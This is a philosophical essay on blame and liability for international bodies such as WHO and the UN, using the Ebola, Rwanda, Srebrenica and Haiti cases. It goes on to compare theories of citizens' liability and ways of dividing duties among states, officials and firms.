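WHO announced an outbreak of Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014. On 31 March the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating patients there, warned that the epidemic had spread over an unprecedented area, but a WHO spokesman publicly played down the warning. In June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first announcement. By then affected countries had reported more than 900 deaths, and the final total was over 11,300.

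WHO could do little more than advise, coordinate and raise the alarm. It did not need its member states' agreement to raise the alarm, because the Director-General makes that decision after consulting a committee of experts. WHO therefore can't blame the delay on a veto.

WHO can fairly be blamed for only part of the 138 days. The largest previous Ebola outbreak had involved 425 cases, and new cases in Guinea fell for a time in the spring, so a careful observer might have expected this outbreak to end as the others had. By the end of June there were more than 700 cases in three countries, and that expectation was no longer reasonable. WHO could have declared an emergency then, about six weeks before it did. The Associated Press later reported on internal documents in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Those risks were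 real, but a declaration is not much use if WHO waits until no government objects to it.

An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reviewed WHO's Ebola response and reported in July 2015. It found the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable, and judged that WHO had neither the capacity nor the organisational culture for a full emergency response. It also criticised governments for keeping WHO short of flexible funds and neglecting the health capacities they had agreed to build. Nearly a quarter of them had imposed travel bans or similar measures that WHO had not recommended.

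Nobody knows how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. More than 90% of the deaths came after WHO's declaration on 8 August, but a declaration doesn't oblige anyone to help, and the United States did not announce a large deployment until mid-September. Two American aid workers had also caught Ebola in July, which may have alarmed rich countries more than anything WHO said. Still, WHO gave up a chance to reduce the death toll, as any body does when it warns late.

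### How the cases differ

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies whose moral agency is hard to determine. WHO and the UN's secretariat pass most of the tests for being a moral agent. The Council's decisions mattered most in Rwanda and Bosnia, but even someone who denies that the Council is one can blame the secretariat for failing to inform it.

In Haiti the UN did harm, whereas in the other three cases the main charge is that a body failed to prevent harm. Most people think the duty not to poison a river is stricter than the duty to stop someone else from poisoning it. The Haitian victims therefore had the strongest claim to compensation, but they got almost nothing. Some of the Srebrenica relatives could claim for a lost 10% chance of survival because they could sue the soldiers' government in its own courts. In these two cases, legal immunity affected who paid compensation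 more than fault did.

WHO's position in 2014 is the closest to that of an advisory panel, since the UN had troops on the ground in the other three cases. But the UN also missed opportunities in those cases that did not require anyone to fire a shot:

| Case | What the body could have done without force | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Told the Security Council about the January cable | Doubtful, because key members wanted a small, cheap mission |
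| Srebrenica | Let the 350 men choose to stay in the compound | A 10% chance for those men, by the court's estimate |
| Haiti | Disposed of the camp's sewage safely | Almost certainly |
| Ebola | Declared an emergency by the end of June | Probably, but nobody knows how much |

### What four failures cannot show about technology

These cases show that a body can do wrong even if it cannot force anyone to obey. They do not show how often such bodies fail, because all four are well known for having gone badly. Successful warnings rarely lead to an inquiry. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, for example, WHO advised travellers to avoid affected areas and openly criticised China, although its authority to do so was unclear, and the outbreak ended within months.

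The list also omits false alarms. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of swine flu in 2009, and this may have made it more hesitant about Ebola. Anyone who studies only the disasters will conclude that international bodies should always speak up sooner.

The four cases are also not independent. Three involve the UN itself, and the fourth involves WHO, a UN specialised agency. Several of the same officials dealt with both Rwanda and Srebrenica, which happened fifteen months apart. A body made up largely of companies or scientists might have different weaknesses.

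Long-run technological risks are also harder to judge than these crises, which involved familiar dangers (genocide, cholera and Ebola) and developed over days or months rather than decades. The UN's investigators could read its cables, but the most important evidence about a technology may be in the files of private companies that have no duty to disclose them.

Judges considering an unprecedented technological disaster would also find it much harder to estimate what a warning could have achieved, because they would have far less evidence. The Dutch judges knew what the Serb forces wanted, how many soldiers they had and how they had treated UN troops before, and their estimate still differed from the lower court's by a factor of three.

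## Responsibility through democratic authorisation

The Srebrenica ruling required the Dutch state to compensate some of the victims' relatives, and the state's money comes from its taxpayers. Most of these taxpayers had nothing to do with the battalion, and some were not yet born in 1995. A common explanation of why they should pay is that the Netherlands is a democracy, so its government acts in their name.

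This appeal to democracy can mean at least three things:

- A group can bear responsibility only if it makes decisions democratically.
- Democratic decision-making makes a group's members liable for its wrongs.
- People who have to answer for a group's actions should have influence over them.

A group can be fit for blame without being democratic. A junta can know that a massacre is wrong and order it anyway, and Collins accepts that dictatorships can be moral agents. If only democracies could be responsible, a government could escape blame by cancelling elections. Democracy may still help, because a free press and an opposition make it harder for a government to ignore moral objections, but a government that has silenced its critics is also to blame for silencing them.

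The claim about influence concerns how to design a group, not who was responsible for something it did. Suppose a treaty makes small states pay a tenth of the cost of any accident at a shared laboratory but gives them no vote on how to run it. Giving them a vote or cancelling the charge would remove the unfairness, but neither change would show who was to blame for an earlier accident.

Most of the philosophical work is on liability, and it concerns states and their citizens.

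### Two arguments that citizens authorise the state

The political theorist John Parrish argues that citizens authorise their state because they need it. Huseby, in *How Should Citizens' Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?*, a 2018 article in the *Journal of Global Ethics*, describes the argument, which has roughly five steps:

1. To live acceptable lives, people need collective defence, law enforcement, economic coordination and basic social services.
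2. Only a state can provide these things.
3. People who need them therefore count as authorising the state, whether or not they ever agreed to it.
4. The state is then their agent, much as a lawyer is a client's agent. It has a general power to act for them and does not need separate permission for each decision.
5. Because the state acts for them, they must bear the consequences unless something overrides that obligation. This includes the consequences of giving it an army.

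Parrish makes an exception when the state's claim to act for its citizens is "obviously bogus". Otherwise, even opponents of a war owe something, though less than its supporters, and they can escape that obligation completely only by permanently cutting ties with the state.

The third step is the weakest. People in a town with one doctor need him, but that doesn't mean they authorise his malpractice. Parrish can reply that the doctor only treats the townspeople, whereas a state acts on its citizens' behalf. But the dispute is about whether a state still acts on their behalf when it commits a wrong.

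Anna Stilz argues that nobody's rights would be secure if everyone interpreted and enforced their own, so people have a moral reason to accept a common arbitrator. Huseby compares this to football teams, which need a referee to decide who is offside even though the referee is sometimes wrong. But the arbitrator must take everyone's interests into account. Drawing on Kant, Stilz requires a state to secure each person's freedom, equality with other subjects and independence as a citizen. She calls such a state a democratic legal state, and argues that its citizens must obey its laws even when they disagree with them, that its acts count as theirs, and that they are liable for the costs.

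Under Stilz's argument, people whom the state excludes are not responsible for its policies. She regards Black Americans who could not vote before the civil rights laws of the 1960s as victims of state policy rather than its authors. Parrish's argument is less demanding and might extend to some undemocratic states, since they also provide defence and policing.

### Sharing costs without sharing blame

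Neither argument implies that all citizens are guilty. Suppose a country of ten million people owes $5 billion for an unjust war, and a court takes $2 million from each of the 100 officials who planned it. That raises $200 million, or 4% of the debt. The remaining $4.8 billion comes to $480 per citizen. A woman who marched against the war might have to pay her share, but nobody has reason to resent her for the war, and she has no reason to feel guilty.

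In *Responsibility for States' Actions*, Collins and Lawford-Smith list reasons other than authorisation why blameless citizens might have to pay, such as having benefited from the wrong or simply being able to remedy it.

### Taking part in the state

In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, Avia Pasternak (2021) argues that citizens can be liable for their state's wrongs because of what they do together. People act together when each intends to do their part in a shared goal. Citizens of a democracy do their part by paying taxes, obeying the law and voting, even if they dislike particular policies, so they share the responsibility for repairing the wrongs that result. Most never chose their citizenship, but people also think they owe something to families they didn't choose. Citizens share this responsibility unless they experience their membership as forced on them, and surveys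 suggest that most citizens of democracies don't experience it that way.

In Pasternak's book, this argument is a fallback. According to Collins's review, Pasternak would ideally charge people in proportion to their blame, but thinks this is almost never practical. Other rules apply if, for example, the residents benefited from the wrong, or if they are rich and the wrong was egregious. If none of these rules fits, "genuinely intentional" citizens share the costs equally. These citizens knowingly take part in the state, and would do so even if they could stop without undue hardship.

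Collins doubts that surveys can identify these people, since someone may feel strongly attached to a country and still leave it given the chance. She also doubts that the burden is usually divided equally. When a government pays compensation by cutting public services, the people who depend most on those services bear more of the burden.

Collins also objects more generally to Pasternak's view that people who act together give up some control and accept the results, good or bad, as in a gamble. She replies that people usually act together to gain control over something they could not influence alone. Governments join international bodies for the same reason, so a government that joins and is then outvoted has not obviously agreed to accept liability for whatever the majority does.

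Collins and Lawford-Smith report that Eric Beerbohm thinks citizens can share blame as well as costs, and may be culpable for complicity in wrongs to which they contributed very little. A voter who deliberately helps to bring about an injustice is one of its principals, while a voter whose chosen representative turns out to act unjustly is more like an accessory. Someone who does not vote can also be complicit, by failing to oppose an injustice. Beerbohm concludes that citizens have a duty to work out what they think justice requires and to test those beliefs.

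This seems too harsh on many voters, who often can't know whether a candidate will have to decide about a war. It is harsher still when the decision belongs to an international body, since very few voters know who represents their country there. It is more plausible to blame someone who backs a candidate because that candidate has promised to keep inspectors out of the country's laboratories.

### Whether citizens are members of the state

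Contrary to these arguments, Lawford-Smith argues in *Not in their name* that the state does not act in its citizens' name. She takes the state to be the government apparatus and its employees, about 300,000 people in Australia. She argues that a state that included its millions of voters would not be a moral agent, because they barely coordinate and so can't act on moral judgments as a body. On her view, ordinary citizens are therefore not culpable for what the state does, but public employees are, in proportion to their role and influence. Even a postal clerk has a tiny share of the blame for a cruel border policy.

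Pasternak objects that a taxpayer helps keep the state running much as the clerk does. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk took the job voluntarily, whereas most citizens have no real choice. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but not to blame the clerk for a policy made in another department. It would be fairer to blame employees only for what they did, or failed to do, in their own jobs.

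Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether voters usually belong to the state, so in *We the People* they present the case for each view. They ask how far voters control what the state does, whether voters share its core goals, and how much influence each voter has. They agree that the answer depends on how much discretion officials have and on whether citizens deliberate together or merely have their votes counted, so the two views may each be right about different countries. Both think that voters belong to the state in Switzerland.

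An international body would do badly on these tests, because voters neither decide which options it considers nor choose among them. This makes it very hard to blame ordinary citizens as members of WHO or the UN, although they may still have to help pay for what those organisations do.

### Victims whom authorisation leaves out

Parrish and Stilz think that American and British citizens owed Iraqis compensation for the 2003 invasion. Huseby replies that their arguments don't support this if the war was illegal or unjust, because an agent acts for a principal only within a mandate. A client bears the loss if her investment manager buys shares that fall in value, but she is not liable merely for having hired the manager if the manager secretly trades on inside information. Similarly, people who authorise a state to defend them have not thereby authorised an unlawful war. They would rather have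 any state than none, but they would also rather have a state that tries to obey the law, and it is unclear why only the first preference should count.

Citizens can authorise a wrong directly, for example by voting for ethnic cleansing in a referendum, but such cases are rare. Victims mostly seek compensation for things that a state had no right to do. If the state's mandate covers only what it may rightly do, its citizens did not authorise most of these wrongs, so authorisation cannot support the victims' claims against them.

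Discrimination raises a similar problem. Suppose a state denies the vote to a racial minority and then owes it compensation. If the other citizens have authorised the state, a racist state must be legitimate enough to act in their name, which is hard to believe. If they haven't, the minority has no claim against them based on authorisation.

Victims of dictatorships have even less to rely on. The abstract of Pasternak's book *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* concludes that most citizens of non-democratic states should not pay for their state's wrongs. Iraq had to pay compensation for invading Kuwait in 1990, although Pasternak thinks its people had every reason to see their membership of the state as forced on them. She would prefer to pursue those who share the blame, but this leaves the victims with nothing if a dictator has spent the money or hidden it well.

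Huseby proposes a wider account of liability to fill the gap. People who are to blame should pay first, but if they can't or won't, liability passes to people who are able to pay. He borrows this idea from Simon Caney's work on climate change. Caney points out that someone always bears the cost of a harm, so if people who can afford it don't pay, the cost falls on people who can't or stays with the victims.

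Of the people able to pay compensation, Huseby usually chooses the citizens of the state that did the harm, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to restrain their government. If those citizens are very poor, or could not have influenced their government, others should pay, perhaps the richest. He accepts that well-off victims may sometimes have to bear their own losses if the only people who could compensate them are poorer and blameless.

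Suppose a rich democracy dumps toxic waste off the coast of a poor country. The democracy's taxpayers should pay, including those who voted against the government. If a poor dictatorship dumps the waste instead, its subjects probably could not have stopped it, so richer countries should pay.

This account covers nearly every victim, but it relies on incentives that Huseby assumes without measuring. One voter can do very little to prevent a war, and the threat of a $480 bill may not change how she votes. Having outsiders pay could also make matters worse by giving a dictator less reason to avoid causing damage. It would be better for richer countries to compensate the victims promptly and then try to recover the money from the dictator.

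### From voter to international body

Applying these arguments to an international body requires a longer chain of authorisation. Voters elect a parliament, the parliament supports and supervises a government, the government instructs a delegate, and the delegates together give the body its mandate and budget.

Voters' control weakens with each step in the chain between them and the international body. If each party does what the one before it wants 80% of the time, and mistakes never cancel out, then after four steps the body would do what the voters wanted only about 41% of the time. Even that estimate is too high for a body with nearly 200 members, which can't follow every delegate's wishes. But voters can still be liable when their control is weak, just as a client can be liable for a lawyer's mistakes without having supervised her. This liability requires an unbroken chain of authorisation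 in which each agent stays within her mandate.

Governments have a firmer link to an international body than citizens have to their state, because governments actually sign treaties, while philosophers only treat citizens as having authorised their state. If a body owes $100 million and a democratic member provides 5% of its budget, that member could reasonably owe $5 million, or 20 cents per person in a country of 25 million.

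It is much harder to argue that the public authorises such a body directly. Parrish's argument would apply only if people needed the body and nothing else could do its job. An advisory panel will rarely qualify, because there may be many others like it. Stilz's argument would apply only to an arbitrator whose decisions people must obey, and a purely advisory body is not one.

The chain also breaks if a member state is a dictatorship, because its delegate speaks for rulers whom the people never authorised. Suppose such states provide 40% of the budget of the body that owes $100 million. If their subjects shouldn't pay, the victims will receive only $60 million unless the rulers pay out of their own wealth or the democratic members pay two thirds more than their normal share. It would be perverse to make the democracies pay more as a penalty for knowingly joining a body with dictatorships,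 since a body that excluded dictatorships might have been useless against the danger. When the members set up the body, they should agree on who will cover the difference, before anyone knows who will need compensation.

Unelected experts can still have democratic authorisation if they speak for others, as when an elected minister appoints a scientist to act for the government. The members of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board spoke only for themselves, so if they had carelessly announced that a danger had passed, they would not have done so in any government's name. WHO and the World Bank might still have been liable for choosing careless members.

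A firm with a seat on a standards committee answers to its directors and shareholders, not to voters. Shareholders authorise a company more clearly than citizens authorise a state, because they choose to buy its shares and can usually sell them. The firm can therefore be liable for how it votes, but it can't claim to act for the public. Firms may influence a body's decisions and leave governments to pay for the mistakes. The principle that those who pay should have influence doesn't prevent this, so bodies also need a rule that makes those with influence pay. For example, a body could require firms to contribute to a compensation fund in return for a vote. Firms that only supply evidence could be exempt, so that the charge doesn't discourage them from sharing what they know.

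Some people suffer the consequences of a decision without having a vote on it. Haiti was a member of the UN, yet the villagers along the Artibonite River had no real say in how a peacekeeping camp disposed of its sewage. If Caney is right, victims who receive no compensation bear the whole burden of the UN's mistakes. The villagers therefore had a much better claim to influence than a taxpayer abroad who might lose a few dollars. A duty to consult people who lived near the camp, and to answer their complaints, might have given them enough influence even without a vote.

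Future people can't authorise what a body does today, but they may inherit responsibility for repairing its wrongs. Pasternak thinks that people can become responsible for repairing an old wrong by taking part in the state that committed it, although Collins notes that Pasternak's argument requires the state to be democratic both when it commits the wrong and when it repairs it. Similarly, a democratic government that chooses to stay in an organisation in 2060 might take on a share of the responsibility for repairing wrongs the organisation committed in 2030.

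Future people who inherit a disaster will never have joined the body whose decision caused it. A government could appoint a guardian to represent them, but living people would choose the guardian and could ignore her advice. Protection for future people therefore has to rest mainly on the duty not to harm them, which applies whoever authorised the decision.

### Whether an international body can be democratic

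An international body might not be democratic even if all its member states are. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He worried that such organisations are bureaucratic and remote from national democratic institutions, and that ordinary citizens take little part in them. Giving every state an equal vote doesn't solve the problem. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly.

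In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik reply that critics hold international organisations to a standard that national democracies don't meet. Interest groups can capture national policy, and an international commitment may help a government to resist them. Democracies also give considerable power to courts and independent central banks, partly to protect minorities and use expertise. The power to make binding agreements is part of a state's sovereignty, and a parliament that gives up some freedom of action through such an agreement gains influence over foreign policies that affect its citizens.

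This is a good defence of joining international bodies, but much of it does not bear on liability. A foreign newspaper might also improve a country's democracy by exposing a corrupt lobby, and nobody would say that its citizens had authorised the newspaper. The argument about sovereignty is more relevant, because it treats joining a body as a democratic decision. Still, a parliament can often change its central bank's mandate alone, while a state cannot rewrite a treaty without the other parties. The state's main protection is the right to leave, which may be of little use if no other body deals with the same danger.

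If Dahl is right, international bodies have a weaker claim to act for the public, but they can still be blameworthy. Otherwise they would be blameless as long as they remained undemocratic, and any reform that gave citizens more say would expose these bodies to blame for the first time.

### Agents that are not democracies

The institutional accounts of French, Erskine and List are more useful for assigning blame than accounts based on democratic authorisation, because they tie responsibility to a body's ability to make its own decisions and respond to moral reasons. The Security Council is not democratic by most standards, but it deliberated before cutting the peacekeeping force in Rwanda, and critics can ask it to defend that decision without first establishing whether any voter authorised it. The institutional accounts are also better for identifying what a body should have done, since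 that depends on its powers and what it knew.

A group can also be democratic without being an agent. If every adult in the world voted once, by telephone, on whether to ban a dangerous technology, the vote might be fairer than any decision the UN has made. But afterwards no organisation would exist to enforce the ban, revise it or take the blame if it failed.

Authorisation is more useful for deciding who should pay when a body has done wrong and can't or won't pay. The institutional accounts can explain why the UN was at fault for the cholera epidemic in Haiti, but not why a Norwegian taxpayer should help to compensate the victims. Authorisation explains this because her elected government is a UN member that helps to fund the organisation and set its mandate.

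Huseby's objection about mandates is also weaker here than in the case of an unlawful war. The peacekeepers had to dispose of their sewage somehow, so the UN was carelessly doing something governments had authorised it to do. An inspectorate that overlooks a dangerous laboratory would be in the same position. Authorisation therefore covers negligence better than deliberate abuse, and negligence is the more likely fault in a body that deals with long-run risks. If the body deliberately exceeds its mandate, or most of its members are dictatorships, its victims will have to rely on something like Huseby's wider account.

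## Dividing responsibility among states, officials, firms and staff

When an international body owes its victims $100 million, each dollar one member state pays reduces what the others owe by a dollar. People often talk about blame the same way, as if blaming a firm more meant blaming its regulator less.

*With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (Miller, 2021) describes a case which suggests that sharing responsibility for an act need not reduce each person's blame. Ten people murder someone by pulling a lever that takes the strength of ten. Each is responsible for a murder, not a tenth of one. If they were dividing a fixed amount of blame, they could halve each person's share by fitting a heavier lever and recruiting ten more people.

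The total responsibility can also be smaller than one would expect from the harm, because some terrible accidents are nobody's fault. So investigators should ask what each party did, what it knew and what it could have done instead, and accept whatever total this gives.

Shares of compensation must add up to 100%, because victims should receive the full amount and no more. The Dutch court's 10% in the Srebrenica case was one such share.

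Duties to prevent harm can overlap. If two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble, each has the full duty to make sure that someone rescues him. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) argue that the law should treat responsibility for complex technologies more like this. At present, when a weapon system causes harm, its manufacturer usually blames the user, and the commander may blame the system. If their responsibilities overlapped, neither could avoid responsibility by blaming the other. Custers and his co-authors accept that overlaps may not close every gap in liability and could discourage innovation.

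### Blaming the body as well as its members

Philip Pettit thinks an organisation can deserve blame beyond whatever its members deserve. He begins *Responsibility incorporated* with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found that the "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. But the courts could not find any individual seriously enough at fault, so nobody received what seemed a fitting penalty.

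Pettit's explanation is that members can have excuses that the organisation lacks. For example, a sailor might be exhausted after a long shift, and his manager might not know it. The company cannot plead exhaustion or ignorance if it drew up the shifts and kept the records. Similarly, the planners of the UN force in Rwanda had a better excuse than the UN for not knowing about the report by the UN's own investigator.

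Critics worry that holding the organisation responsible will shield the people in it. Miller points out that an organisation cannot feel moral pressure by itself. Someone has to call the vote that changes a bad policy, and if "the organisation" is supposed to take responsibility, each member can expect somebody else to call it.

One reply is that members inherit a share of the organisation's blame. Miller thinks this is unfair to some of them. In one of her cases, three engineers at a car company vote on whether a cheap ignition switch is safe, and one votes against it. The board approves the switch, and six drivers die. Miller supposes that the engineer who voted against it kept complaining to her superiors, wrote to the board and published her concerns online, until the company demoted her. She doesn't deserve any of the blame. A share light enough to be fair to her would be too light to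 make anyone else act.

This is a good objection to blaming everyone who works at an organisation for what it does. But it doesn't refute Pettit's main claim, because one can blame the car company without blaming the engineer who tried to stop it.

*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants that corporations can be morally responsible but argues that nobody should hold them responsible, partly because anything useful this achieves could be achieved in other ways. That is fairly plausible for a firm, since a court can fine it without deciding whether it is a moral agent, but less plausible for an international organisation that has immunity from the courts, because criticism may be the only sanction available. Blaming an organisation can shield the people within it, but inquiries can reduce this danger by also naming the posts whose holders could have changed the faulty procedure.

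### Five votes against a warning

Suppose a panel of seven needs four votes to issue a warning. Two members vote for it and five vote against. The panel issues no warning, and a disaster follows that a warning would have made less likely.

If any one of the five had voted the other way, there would have been only three votes in favour. So if people are responsible only for results they could have changed alone, none of the five is responsible for the panel's silence. This looks like a responsibility shortfall, in which individual blame adds up to too little.

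This reasoning is flawed, though, because it implies that the fifth vote against the warning cleared everyone of responsibility. If only four members had voted against it, any one of them could have saved it, and all four would be responsible.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) says that philosophers, including Pettit, have been too quick to find shortfalls like this, and proposes a test with two main parts.

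1. Did the person's act help to cause the outcome? An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce the outcome. Four votes against the warning were enough to block it, and three were not. Each of the five opponents belongs to several sets of exactly four, and each set would have failed without that person's vote. So all five votes were causes.
2. Could the person have avoided being a cause? A member who had voted for the warning would have belonged to none of these sets, even though the panel would still have stayed silent.

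Braham and Van Hees call this second condition the "avoidance potential", which is meant to capture when one can reasonably demand that someone should have acted differently. All five opponents meet both conditions, so all are responsible for the silence, provided they understood what they were voting on.

Real gaps in responsibility can still arise when people have good excuses. Suppose the panel's secretariat divides the evidence into seven files, each of which looks harmless alone. The five opponents might then be voting reasonably on what they have read, even though the panel holds enough evidence to justify a warning. But they are excused only if they had no reason to ask what was in the other files, which would be hard to believe on a panel whose purpose is to detect danger.

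Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, in a large class of situations, a procedure that no single person controls can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. A void is an outcome for which nobody is responsible, and fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. For example, if a panel works by consensus, one member might block a warning while another blocks research funding. Each is responsible for what they blocked, but neither is responsible for the combined outcome, in which the public has no warning and no research.

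A chair who decided everything alone would be responsible for the whole result, but few governments would join a panel run that way. Investigators of an ordinary panel should therefore expect responsibility to be divided, and should ask separately who was responsible for the missing warning and who was responsible for the missing research.

### Taking more care in a group

Miller agrees that most shortfalls are only apparent, but for a different reason. She thinks people should take more care when they act in a group than when they act alone, because a group gives them more power to cause or prevent harm. A driver who buys one car part with a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously can ignore the risk. If a manufacturer buys a million such parts, the chance that at least one will fail is about 63%, so the manager who orders them has to consider it.

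Some members also have what Miller calls caretaker duties, because they have enough knowledge and authority to change how the group works. Parents similarly have duties to restrain a child who can't yet restrain itself. The people who designed the car company's approval process had caretaker duties. They let three engineers settle a life-and-death question by majority vote, in a report that left no room for dissent. They may have done this years before anyone proposed the switch, so an investigator who examined only the final vote might find nobody seriously at fault.

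On the panel of seven, the caretakers might include the chair who let the secretariat split up the evidence and the governments that gave dissenting members no way to publish their views. The standard rises as people learn. Miller says the first plane crash from an unforeseen combination of causes may be excusable, but if another plane crashes for the same reason, even at a different airline, someone has probably been careless. By this standard, no international body can now plausibly claim it didn't know that an office might fail to pass on alarming cables.

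Caretaker duties probably explain most, but perhaps not all, of the cases that have led philosophers to blame groups. Over forty years, a dozen directors might each make a sensible change to a reporting system, and together the changes might leave it useless. If every director took all the care that Miller asks for, she would presumably say that nobody is to blame. Under Pettit's argument in *Responsibility Incorporated*, one can still blame the organisation if it could have reviewed the system as a whole. That option is worth keeping for risks that build up over decades, but only as a last resort, after checking whether some director should have ordered the review.

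### Principles for dividing a duty

Before anything has gone wrong, there is no blame to assign, and the question is who should do what to prevent it. Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development* is a project that compares answers to this question for AI. It judges them by their effects on safety, democracy and the promotion of AI. Its researchers, the political scientist Maria Hedlund and the philosopher Erik Persson, examine five principles from the debate about climate change:

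- Effectiveness gives duties to those who would achieve the most with them. These are usually large firms, the governments of rich countries and influential international organisations.
- Equality gives everyone the same duties. Alternatively, it divides duties in whatever way will spread the risks and benefits of AI more evenly.
- Desert gives larger duties to those who have caused the problem. Because most of the harm from AI would lie in the future, Persson and Hedlund apply this to people who are creating risks or potential benefits.
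- Need looks at who is most vulnerable. In climate policy, it usually means that poor countries should do less.
- Ability gives larger duties to those with more knowledge, money or power.

Ability limits every other basis for assigning responsibility, because "ought" implies "can". But if there is a good reason for a poor country to help oversee a technology but the country has no experts, other countries may have a duty to help it train some.

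Persson and Hedlund also claim that responsibility should come with influence. They imagine an organisation whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the organisation's finances but forbids it to make financial decisions. This would be unfair to the board and irrational. The claim complicates the principle of need, because excusing vulnerable people from a duty can become a reason to exclude them from decisions.

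A firm that offers to take responsibility for writing the safety standards for its own products is asking for power as much as accepting a burden. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* examines whether each duty is a burden or an asset to the party that holds it. For example, a duty to open its laboratory to inspectors is mainly a burden to a firm, but a duty to advise the government on how inspections should work can be a considerable asset.

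### A case with four parties

Suppose a firm in a rich country has developed a tool for designing microbes. An accident would do the most damage in a nearby poor country with few hospitals. An international body wants 120 specialists to test the tool for dangers, and the firm, the two countries and the body itself have to supply them.

The firm employs 600 suitable specialists, the rich country 360, the body 180 and the poor country 60. The firm is responsible for three quarters of the risk because it built the tool, and the rich country for a quarter because it subsidised the work. All these figures are illustrative, and so are the shares that follow from them:

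| Party | Equality | Ability | Desert | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 30 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Rich country | 30 | 36 | 30 | 40 |
| International body | 30 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| Poor country | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under equality, each party supplies the same number of specialists. Under ability, each supplies specialists in proportion to how many it has, and under desert, in proportion to the risk it has created. Under need, the poor country is excused and the other parties divide the work equally. Effectiveness would give results close to those of ability, except that the firm's specialists might be poor at finding faults in their own employer's product.

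Depending on the principle, the firm would supply between 30 and 90 specialists, and the international body between none and 40. Under desert, the body would supply none because it created none of the risk, although it exists to test for danger. Equality looks unreasonable for the poor country, which would have to give up half its specialists. Under every principle, no other party should do more than the firm, so the firm can't use philosophers' disagreement as a reason to do less than the others.

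Dividing the cost according to what each party deserves to pay seems fairest, but choosing the testers in the same proportions would be a bad idea, because 90 of the 120 would then be judging their own employer. The firm could instead pay for 90 specialists and let the international body hire them. The poor country could contribute nothing and still vote on which dangers to test for, since its people would suffer most from a mistake.

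A party needs whatever influence its duty requires, and paying a bill requires very little. People can also have a claim to influence because they are in danger, even if they have no duties. This view differs slightly from the claim that responsibility brings influence.

### States

States' votes are usually the easiest to assess because they are recorded. On the panel of seven, which needed four votes in favour, an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against. A government that abstained to avoid offending anyone would have helped to block the warning. The two governments that voted in favour did not help to block it, but they still have duties after losing the vote. They can publish the evidence themselves, restrict the technology at home and ask for another vote when there is something new to consider.

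A veto concentrates responsibility on the member that uses it. If six members want to issue a warning and the seventh vetoes it, only the seventh could have changed the result of that vote. The other six may still have to answer for accepting the veto rule. But accepting it may have been the right decision if a powerful state would not have joined without it and the body would have been useless without that state.

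Threats of a veto are harder to trace than vetoes that are cast. If other members know that a government will block a proposal, they may not make it, and the record will show no veto. They can prevent this by making the proposal anyway, so that the government has to oppose it openly.

States also have control through funding. Suppose a body spends its $50 million annual budget on inspecting 25 laboratories at $2 million each, and a state that provides a fifth of the budget stops paying. Five laboratories then go uninspected. The body's 20 other members could cover the shortfall for $500,000 each. If they don't, they are to blame for failing to do so, but the state that caused the shortfall is no less to blame.

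A state can also pay its full share but insist on choosing the projects. If it will fund only research into natural diseases, and the body neglects laboratory accidents as a result, the state has influenced the body's priorities without voting on them. The state should be held responsible for the neglect, especially if the body warned it about what the money would not cover.

The country where a firm has its headquarters can change the law that the firm has to obey, which an international body can't do. Voting for a strong declaration abroad is a poor substitute for regulating the firm at home.

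### Officials

How much blame an official deserves depends partly on how much discretion they had. WHO's Director-General can decide whether to declare an international emergency, whereas a national delegate usually votes on instructions from home. But a delegate can tell the government that its instructions are mistaken and ask for new ones. Sometimes ministers have no real opinion and approve whatever the delegate suggests, which gives the delegate far more discretion than their formal role suggests.

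Custers and his co-authors suggest that one party might be responsible for identifying a problem without being responsible for solving it. This division suits inspectors and other officials who can report a danger but can't stop it. An inspector who finds that a laboratory stores dangerous samples in a faulty freezer may have no power to close the laboratory, but she can tell somebody who does, so her lack of authority would not excuse her for saying nothing.

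A duty to report is of little use unless someone else has a duty to respond, because warnings could otherwise pile up without anyone acting on them. The simplest remedy is to name the person who must answer each report and to set a deadline. If the deadline passes without an answer, the inspector who made the report should take it to someone more senior. Her duty was to inform someone who would deal with the problem, and she now has reason to think she hasn't done so.

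Officials may also report everything to protect themselves. A director who receives forty alarms a week will soon stop reading them. It is better to ask inspectors how serious a problem is and what they think should happen next, even though this exposes them to criticism if they are wrong.

Senior officials have caretaker duties as well. They decide whether a junior colleague's doubts stay in the final draft that goes to the member states. If they remove those doubts, they take on responsibility for the members' ignorance, and the members have a better excuse for not acting.

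### Firms

A firm usually has the most direct control over a technology. It decides whether to build, release or withdraw a product, and it can often act much faster than a government could compel it to.

In *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, Lechterman describes a traditional view in political philosophy that principles of justice apply to a society's major institutions and not directly to firms or technologies. On this view, governments should set fair rules and firms need only follow them, so an AI company that tries to promote equality or consult the public on its own initiative may be taking over decisions that belong to public institutions. Others argue that the principles should apply directly to AI models or to the people who develop them. Lechterman thinks AI requires at least a major upgrade of existing theories of who should do what.

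The traditional view is more convincing about equality than about safety. A factory owner shouldn't poison a river even if no law forbids it. The view also relies on institutions that can set the rules, and these are often missing across borders. Still, the worry about private power is serious. A firm shouldn't expose the world to a grave risk just because no law prevents it, but this duty doesn't entitle the firm to decide alone how much risk the world should accept. It can respect both points by holding back a dangerous product and giving governments the evidence they need to make rules.

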